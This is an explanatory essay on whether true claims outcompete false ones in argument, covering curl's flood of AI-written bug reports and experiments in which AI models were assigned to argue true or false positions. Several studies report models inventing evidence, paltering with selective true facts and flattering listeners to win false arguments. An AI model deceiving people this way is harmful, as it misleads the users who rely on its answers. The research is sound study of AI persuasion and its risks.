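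In one version the denier, Mr Miller, says nobody should have to accept a vaccine that is not 100% safe. The advocate, Mr Smith, calls this an "impossible expectation", since not even aspirin is 100% safe, and adds that official laboratories test every batch. Mr Miller's speech is about 110 words and Mr Smith's combined reply about 165, a ratio of 1.5. That is well short of ten, but it leaves out the time an advocate needs to prepare.

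On average, attitudes towards vaccination or climate action fell by 0.32 standard deviations after the discussion, and intentions to act fell by 0.21. The damage was greatest when nobody replied. Replies that exposed the technique reduced it by 0.31 standard deviations for both measures, and replies that gave the facts reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from combining the two, and no sign that rebuttal backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people less willing to act than before, even when an advocate had replied.

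Schmid and Betsch also suggest a way to reply with less effort. They say most arguments against vaccination fall under five topics and use five techniques, so an advocate can prepare five messages and reuse them. In the cost model, this spreads the effort of one refutation over many claims. The experiments measured opinions right after the discussion, so the benefit may fade. They also didn't test what happens when an advocate falsely accuses an honest speaker of using a denier's technique. A false accusation would take as little effort as a true one, and an audience might find it equally convincing.

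In these experiments, everyone assigned to a reply received it. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) considers what journalists can do, such as giving each position as much weight as its evidence deserves. Outside a studio, nobody controls who hears the reply. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that a correction has to match the scale and speed of the falsehood and reach the people who believed it. First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* reports early data from 2016 in which false reports were typically debunked after about 13 hours, and many more tweets were about the false stories than about the fact-checks. If an opponent answers 20% of the claims and 30% of listeners see each answer, the average listener sees answers to 6% of the claims.

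### Security reports to curl

AI has made plausible technical claims very easy to produce, and the effect on one software project is unusually well documented. curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, but its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was considering ending the scheme. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. He suspected that many of the other bad reports also involved AI, but could not be sure.

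Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in 20 identified a genuine vulnerability, so the team worked 30 to 240 hours for each one it found. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could use up all that time. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that a 200-word fake document cost between 1 and 4 cents to generate with an OpenAI model of the time. At that price, a 1,000-word security report would have cost at most 20 cents.

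Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee and refunding it if their report was sound. This would have made false claims more expensive without penalizing true ones, but he thought it was too hostile for an open project, and curl had no system for handling the money. Banning people did not work because they could open new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards on February 1, 2026, though Stenberg had recognized that this might also drive away skilled researchers.

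The slop then disappeared, probably more because of AI than because of the rewards. As early as December 13, 2025, Stenberg noted in the weekly email *Daniel's week* that people had used AI tools to find all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, though he called two of that week's six reports clear slop. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, at or above its level in 2024. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he thought the main reason was that the tools had improved.

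As the share of vulnerability reports that were right tripled, so did the number of wrong ones the team had to examine. In mid-2025 the project received about two reports a week, of which roughly 1.9 were not vulnerabilities. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, and the reports were long and detailed (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). At seven a week and a confirmation rate of 15%, about six were not vulnerabilities, though many of these described real bugs that were not security problems.

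The maintainers could still tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, so true reports kept a large advantage over false ones. But checking the reports took up the maintainers' evenings. They took all of July off from vulnerability reports, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Anyone who stops listening to save time turns away true claims along with false ones, and some of the reports were too important for the project to do this permanently. In October it fixed one of its worst flaws in years, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found the flaw with the company's new scanning service.

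### Does AI make refutation cheaper too?

Truth keeps some advantage in security reports. A good report includes a reproducer, a small program or set of commands that triggers the flaw. Maintainers can run it instead of having to trust hundreds of lines of explanation. Stenberg says that writing one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". AI has therefore made true claims easier to prove, and a project can reasonably be more suspicious of a report without a reproducer.

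*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of how people use language models to spread and detect false content, concludes that attacks are increasingly outpacing defences, and that the AI systems used for detection have become targets themselves. But AI can also respond to each person's own reasons for a belief with little effort, as it does in conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

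If AI reduced the effort of making claims and refuting them by the same factor, the share of claims answered in the cost model would stay the same, because it depends on the ratio of c to r. But listeners would have more to check. If both took a hundredth of the effort, the debate about evolution would contain 4,500 claims and 900 replies, and the audience would still have only an evening to listen. The judge's checking budget would then be the limit, however good the replies were.

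curl's maintainers had a taste of this in November 2026, when Anthropic's scanner sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. After several days of work they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about, and the maintainers avoided this only because they understood the code well enough to check.

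## What do listeners rely on when they cannot check an argument?

A reader who did not know curl's code could not have seen that one of the scanner's recommended fixes was backwards. Such a reader would have had to rely on features such as the reporter's reputation or the length and polish of the report. Psychologists call these peripheral cues, because people can use them to judge an argument without examining its content.

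People sometimes rely on cues, such as an argument's source, because they don't care much about the question. Petty and colleagues (1981) had participants listen to a case for comprehensive exams for final-year students. Participants with little personal stake found it much more persuasive if they thought it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education rather than a high-school class. Those with more at stake judged it by the quality of its arguments. But motivation does not help people judge arguments they cannot follow at all.

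A cue helps a listener only if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. Let a be the chance that a speaker with the true answer displays the cue, and b the chance that a speaker with the false answer does. If the listener believes every speaker who displays the cue and no one else, the truth advantage is a − b. For example, if 70% of speakers with the true answer have a doctorate and 50% of those with the false answer do, the advantage is 20 percentage points. If doctorates were so easy to buy that every speaker had one, the advantage would be zero. It becomes negative if speakers with the false answer work harder to acquire the cue and so display it more often.

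### Credentials in the courtroom

Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, but may not understand the scientific evidence. For *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company. The mock jurors then each gave a verdict without discussing the case.

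The researchers varied the biochemist's credentials and vocabulary. He either had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. He either said in plain words that PCBs had caused liver disease in animals, or spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the simple and complex versions conveyed equivalent information.

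| Biochemist's credentials and testimony | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, complex | 91% | 96% |
| Weaker, complex | 64% | 49% |
| Strong, simple | 64% | 53% |
| Weaker, simple | 83% | 70% |

In the study by Cooper and colleagues, strong credentials made the biochemist more convincing when the testimony was complex. When it was simple, strong credentials made the biochemist less convincing, but that difference could easily have been chance. The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the percentages for complex testimony correspond to roughly 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for that difference, but Fisher's exact test, which it names as its method, gives about 0.18 for those numbers. The jurors' estimates of probability support the paper's conclusion much better.

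The biochemist with strong credentials was also more convincing when he was harder to understand. The average estimate was 96% in that case, compared with 53% when he was easier to understand. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this and could not fully explain it. If the result holds generally, speakers with strong credentials have a reason to deliberately make their arguments too hard for listeners to check.

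The jurors had paid attention to the trial, correctly answering on average 7.3 of 10 true-or-false questions about it, compared with about five expected from guessing. But remembering what an expert said is much easier than knowing whether it is right.

The experiment shows that credentials can sway jurors, but it doesn't measure whether experts with better credentials are right more often, because the case was fictitious and had no true verdict. The video also left out cross-examination, which might have exposed a weak argument. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research.

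### Meaningless mathematics

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested a cue that, unlike credentials, had no connection with knowledge. He asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two published studies and rate the quality of each study from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He picked one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither study had anything to do with sequential effects.

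The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Experience reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Presumably the mathematics, science and technology graduates were less impressed because they could see that the equation made no sense, but Eriksson notes that the groups may have differed in other ways.

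Eriksson's experiment does not seem to have a direct replication, and two attempts to repeat similar findings failed. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) could not reproduce the result. Another entry, FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, covers the claim that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant information from a more basic science. Boyce and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect, but their test may not have been sensitive enough, because they also did not clearly confirm that people prefer good explanations to bad ones, a particularly strong result in the original study.

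However, *There's more to the multimedia effect than meets the eye* (2017) reported that adding graphs to problems had no overall benefit for students, but made them more likely to believe the accompanying statements. Together, these studies suggest that decorative cues sometimes persuade people, though probably less reliably than the early experiments implied.

The cues listeners rely on when they cannot check an argument are now very easy to produce. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that do research automatically, rates pseudoscientific reports partly on how well their formulas and models create an "appearance of rigor". AI judges have their own cues, such as length, and favor longer answers.

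### A novice and two experts

Philosophers have asked which cues a listener would be justified in using. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none worth relying on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Replying in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that people use such evidence but argues that it cannot rescue someone who is genuinely unsure whom to trust.

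A novice who cannot assess the arguments can still watch how the debate goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point and the other leaves some unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. But counting unanswered points also rewards the Gish gallop, in which a debater makes more points than an opponent has time to answer. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

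Counting the experts on each side works only if they have formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a novice starts out undecided, one endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true to 80%. A second endorsement from an equally reliable expert who worked independently raises it to 94%. But if the second person is the disciple of a guru and repeats whatever the guru says, the probability stays at 80%, and a thousand more disciples would not change it. For a second expert Y to add anything to the endorsement of expert X, it must be the case that

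If X endorses a claim, Y is more likely to endorse it too when the claim is true than when it is false.

A disciple's agreement with a guru adds no evidence for a claim if the disciple is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, even if he agrees only 40% of the time. Goldman concludes that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew roughly how each group formed its beliefs should not side with the creationists.

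Levy replies that novices usually cannot tell how independent experts are. Scientists constantly and rightly depend on one another. A biologist may accept evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. Climate contrarians exploit this dependence to dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. To see why they are wrong, a novice would need to know how much deference is normal in climate science, which is itself expert knowledge.

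Credentials have a similar weakness, because the losing side of a scientific dispute can usually find somebody who has them. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with campaigners spreading doubt about science. Credentials are also only as reliable as the field that awards them. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. That may be right for some fields but not for all, since astronomers can predict eclipses.

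Information about an expert's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose the non-profit reports were all correct and the companies funded reports on a similar mix of drugs. Even if every unfavourable company report was also correct, a favourable report would raise the probability that a drug deserved one from 62% to only about 65%. The companies may have funded reports on more promising drugs, which would make their reports more trustworthy than this. Contrarians also accuse climate scientists of having financial motives, because many depend on research grants. Levy thinks the accusation is mistaken but that a novice would struggle to show why.

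Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence. A novice in 2001 could not have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see the answer. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if the novice has no idea how they make them. The same reasoning applies to mechanics who fix cars and, in principle, to an AI adviser whose answers a user can check later. Levy points out that success is not always so visible. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Jurors also cannot investigate the track records of expert witnesses.

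Levy concludes that these criteria only extend people's trust from sources they already trust to new ones. People who trust universities check whether an expert has a university post, and people who trust a rival institution check whether it approves of the expert. Both groups use the same method, and which one reaches the truth depends on the sources they trusted at the start.

Levy remarks that if a track record were easy to read, people would already have used it, and the dispute would probably be over. This is a strong objection to using cues to settle disputes that have lasted for years. But it also implies that lasting disputes are an unrepresentative sample. On many other questions, cues may work so well that no dispute arises. Cues are least useful where someone has both the motive and the money to imitate them.

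### Refusing to be persuaded

If false arguments sound as good as true ones and the cues are unreliable, a listener can decide not to be persuaded at all. Scott Alexander describes this strategy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay about reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky. When Alexander was young, Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed and ignore any argument to the contrary.

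Alexander calls this "the correct Bayesian action", because an argument's convincingness is no evidence if false arguments are equally convincing. How good a listener has to be at judging arguments before it pays to listen depends on how good their starting beliefs are. Take a consultancy with two possible answers, and let s be the chance that the judge's starting belief is right. A judge who ignores the consultant is right with probability s. A judge who listens is right with probability ½ + (t − f)/2, where t − f is the truth advantage. Listening is therefore better only if

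t − f > 2s − 1.

If the judge starts with no idea, s is ½ and any truth advantage makes listening worthwhile. If the judge's starting beliefs are right 90% of the time, the advantage has to exceed 80 percentage points. It is therefore reasonable to ignore a brilliant argument against a well-established view, but not arguments about something nobody has looked into.

Listeners who refuse to be persuaded by arguments they cannot check also miss true claims. Suppose a reader meets 100 surprising theories about ancient history, all with excellent arguments, and five of them are true. A reader who believes every excellent argument acquires 95 false beliefs and five true ones. A reader who refuses to believe any of them acquires neither. Refusal works well here only because most of the theories are false, and it would do worse than believing everything if most of them were true. Even with only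 five true theories, refusing would be a mistake if accepting a true one did more than 19 times as much good as accepting a false one did harm. That is unlikely in ancient history, but might happen with a new treatment for a fatal disease.

Refusing to consider arguments therefore limits a persuader's power without giving truth any advantage, and it can even reduce an advantage truth already has. Suppose somebody who considers every argument accepts 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a truth advantage of 20 percentage points. If they start ignoring nine arguments out of ten, they will accept 8% of true claims and 6% of false ones. Liars will fool them only a tenth as often, but the truth advantage will fall to 2 points.

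Alexander accepts this drawback for most people. He thinks those who never learn to distrust clever arguments are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong. Responsible doctors compromise by ignoring exciting new studies until specialist institutions have evaluated them, so they still depend on somebody examining the arguments.

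Experts who refuse to argue can also leave curious people with only one side of the case. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls that as a teenager he was impressed by claims about the ruins of Atlantis and looked up sceptics' responses. He found mockery and appeals to the authority of historians, but no explanation of the supposed ruins.

Making people more suspicious can have the same drawback as refusal. In an experiment that Tulin and Pantazi describe in *Echoes of Doubt*, participants watched videos about how AI tools can create political disinformation. They then classified more news as false but became no better at distinguishing true news from false.

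Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had slightly more success in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They taught people to recognize strategies that often appear in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority, and reminded them that using such a strategy does not make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 US adults, the training did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. On unfamiliar topics, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was wider among trained people than untrained people by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. The benefit may be very small (the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims stayed the same.

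The reminder may be essential. When Guo and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model from 2025, the strategies without the reminder, it became less inclined to believe true claims but no less inclined to believe false ones. For claims the model had no factual knowledge about, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims fell from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96.

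### Giving listeners a way to check

Another approach is to make checking easier, so that listeners need cues less. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* (2026), an experiment with 477 people and an AI health assistant that gave false answers. Participants thought they were helping test a new product, and each chose one question from a list. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

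Half of the study's design tested a cue, how conversational the assistant was. People trusted the false answers more when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a friendly manner suppresses the usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. Manner is a poor guide to truth because a chatbot can be equally friendly whether its answer is right or wrong.

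The researchers also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to click one. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, but they may already have been more suspicious than those who didn't. Requiring everyone in a group to click avoids this problem.

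Because every answer in the experiment was false, any tool that made people distrust the assistant would have looked successful. A test of whether verification gives truth an advantage would also need true answers, to see whether people still believed them after checking. The Debrief describes a study of AI labels that shows why this matters, since the labels made misinformation more credible and may have reduced trust in correct scientific information.

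Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that prompting people to verify the answers of AI search engines did not make them more likely to do so. People checked more when they already doubted an answer, and less when it cited highly credible sources. That is a sensible use of limited time if the sources really support the answer, but it also makes people less likely to check a false answer that cites a respected source.

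## Does a single AI speaker persuade better for true claims than for false ones?

Since 2025, several research teams have run consultancies in which an AI speaker was randomly assigned to defend the true side or the false one. Two of the teams did not let listeners look anything up, so listeners had little besides their own knowledge to check the arguments against.

### Conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to have a text conversation with an AI model, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories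 false and 2% true, so an AI arguing against a theory was almost always arguing for the true position.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards a research group had removed by further training. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The AI was thus slightly more persuasive when arguing for the falsehood, but the difference could easily be chance. Results were similar in a second experiment with 814 participants and the ordinary GPT-4o of the time, where belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9 points respectively. After GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was using chemtrails (aircraft trails that supposedly contain secret chemicals) to control behaviour.

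Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Participants started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

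Listeners showed little sign of noticing the false claims. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the AI's checkable claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against them. Yet people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more new information from them. This may be partly because invented evidence is always new to the listener. The participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have liked hearing that they were right. When the researchers pooled the ratings from all four of their experiments, the AI that argued against the theories scored slightly higher.

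### Speakers who will not mislead

In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The researchers call these results exploratory because they had not registered the experiment separately in advance, but the gap between the two effects is large.

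Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was told to. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the unrestricted GPT-4o's effect.

A speaker can therefore mislead people effectively with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. Like the used-car dealer, the AI was allowed to hide evidence but not invent it, and somebody discussing chemtrails with a chatbot probably doesn't know which facts are missing.

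The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four leading models of the time under their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. On average, these three models moved belief by about 20 points in each direction. Making false claims more often did not obviously help. When promoting a theory, Claude made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 89%, but Claude was more persuasive.

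When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, by contrast, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Truth had a very large advantage with GPT-5.2 because of how OpenAI had built the model, so the result isn't evidence about whether listeners can recognize a false argument. The advantage lasts only as long as people use models that behave this way.

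Costello and colleagues found that listeners themselves favoured truth in one respect, which was what they were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After an AI had argued for the theory, posts in its favour increased by only 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was clearly more than chance. People may be more careful with claims they put their name to, since spreading a false story can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs that an AI creates would spread less than true ones, even when people hold both with equal confidence.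 However, the posts were never published, so the experiment measured only what people intended to share.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI might have misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. But the second AI had the full transcript and the first one's instructions, it spoke last, and the listener already knew about the deception. These conditions rarely occur together outside an experiment.

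### Quiz answers with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and changing a listener's belief is not quite the same as getting them to choose an answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured which answers people chose. (Some papers cite this study under Philipp Schoenegger, the first author listed on an earlier version.) They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted either with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or with a person who was paid whenever the quiz taker chose the answer that person argued for. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

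| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 40.4 points |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 40.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 37.5 points |

People who worked alone (the first row) were right 70.2% of the time, so a persuader whom everybody ignored would have had an advantage of 40.4 points (70.2 minus 29.8), which is more than Claude's 37.5. By this measure, neither the human persuaders nor Claude added to the advantage that true answers already had. The paper also reports how often people followed the persuader. Those figures show a larger advantage for truth, of 43 points for Claude and 50 for humans, or about 3 and 9 points above the baseline.

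Truth looks more persuasive when each effect is measured as a share of the answers that could have changed. Without a persuader, 29.8% of answers would have been wrong and 70.2% right. Claude reduced wrong answers by 12.2 percentage points (41%) when it argued for the truth, and right answers by 15.1 points (22%) when it argued for the falsehood. The corresponding reductions for human persuaders were 26% and 11%. Assuming nobody moved away from the answer the persuader was defending, persuaders overturned wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones. But there were more right answers to overturn, so people who heard equal amounts of good and bad advice ended up no more accurate than people who heard none.

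In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, people who heard the model's arguments answered 70.7% of questions correctly on average, compared with 75.3% for people working alone. They got 83.6% right when DeepSeek argued for the truth and 57.8% when it argued for the falsehood.

### Reasoning problems

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, kept the true answer from starting with an advantage by choosing questions according to what each listener already believed. Participants first answered 30 deliberately tricky questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. They got about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those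 again. On the fifth, which was the main test, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so the adviser could succeed only by changing the participant's mind. In three of the four experiments, that first answer was equally likely to have been right or wrong.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5. On the final question, about which the student had little confidence, GPT-4.5 changed the student's mind 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one. The difference was well within what chance could produce. The students' accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

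The third experiment gave the first sign that arguing itself might help truth. Half of the 420 students talked with the AI, and the other half saw only a bare hint that named one answer as correct. Among students who never found out whether their answers were right, the AI won 81% of the early conversations in which it disagreed with the student and was right, and 48% of those in which it was wrong. The bare hints worked 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. If the true answers had simply seemed more plausible on second thought, true hints should also have worked better than false ones.

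Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance. On the early questions, one group had an adviser who was always right and the other had one who was always wrong, so the effect of a claim's truth can't be separated from the effect of the adviser's record. In the first conversation, before there was any record, the AI won 65% of the time when it argued for the truth and 59% when it argued for the falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in first conversations was much larger in the second experiment, 88% against 54%.

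The fourth experiment was a better test, because the researchers had planned the comparison and randomly assigned the adviser a true or false answer to defend on the final question. The AI adviser this time was GPT-5, and the experiment also included human advisers with the same instructions to persuade. The 263 listeners were American adults who had answered the questions with about 90% confidence. Human advisers won 65% of the time with the true answer and 33% with the false one, a truth advantage of 32 percentage points. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, an advantage of 15 points. If each adviser defended true and false answers equally often, the formula that links the truth advantage to accuracy implies that listeners would be right about 66% of the time after talking to a person and 57.5% after talking to GPT-5.

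The experiment's clearest result is that GPT-5 was more persuasive than humans for both true and false claims, especially false ones. The experiment does not show that AI halved the advantage of truth, because the difference between the human and AI gaps in persuasiveness between true and false claims was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The AI's own gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), while the human gap easily met it.

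The human advisers' advantage did not come from accurate evidence. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

### Who resists a false argument

Jones and colleagues then pooled, from all four experiments, 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the listener and its record could not have affected the comparison. The AI won 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for the falsehood. Nearly all of this advantage came from confident listeners. The researchers estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident.

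Confidence protected these people mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success fell from 82% to 60% when it was trying to talk people out of a correct answer, but only from 83% to 77% when it was trying to talk them out of a wrong one. Someone who is confident for good reasons probably has facts or a method to test the AI's argument against, while someone who is confidently wrong may discover during the conversation that they have neither. This fits the idea that an answer can be demonstrated only to people who know enough to recognize it.

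This also helps explain why the conspiracy experiments found no average advantage for truth. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure, and for such people Jones and colleagues would have predicted almost no difference between truth and falsehood. Everyday users are probably usually unsure too, because people mostly ask an AI about things they do not know. Even in the reasoning experiments, participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

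People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right to begin with, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with successful persuasion, although an adviser may also flatter people because they are already starting to agree.

Some of the advantage again came from speakers who stopped defending a falsehood. The AI advisers openly gave up their position in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they had a true one. Almost half of these cases concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half of its ten-day size on day 5, and it gave up this answer 54% of the time. The right answer is day 9, since one more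 doubling takes the starter to full size. The AI never gave up some other false answers, perhaps because their errors were harder to expose in a single step.

When the conversations in which the AI gave up are excluded, the overall truth advantage shrinks and falls just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence becomes slightly stronger. Excluding them may understate the advantage, because a listener who understood the problem well may have forced the AI to give up. But GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. If newer models are better at following instructions to defend a falsehood, truth will lose this part of its advantage.

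### Feedback and track records

A listener who cannot judge an argument might still learn which speakers to believe. Philosophers have suggested that track records are perhaps a novice's best guide, and Jones and colleagues tested whether people use them. In their first experiment, GPT-4.5 was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the AI won 95% of the time if it had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong.

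In the second experiment, the students received no feedback, and the AI's track record made no difference. The AI won 90% of the time when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong. The third experiment repeated the comparison with questions that the students had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the AI talked 67% of the students out of the right answer when it had always been right and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

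Track records are therefore least useful where listeners need them most. A student who hears the correct answer a minute later can learn whom to trust, but someone who takes an AI's advice on diet or a career may wait years for a result, and even then may not be able to tell whether the advice caused it.

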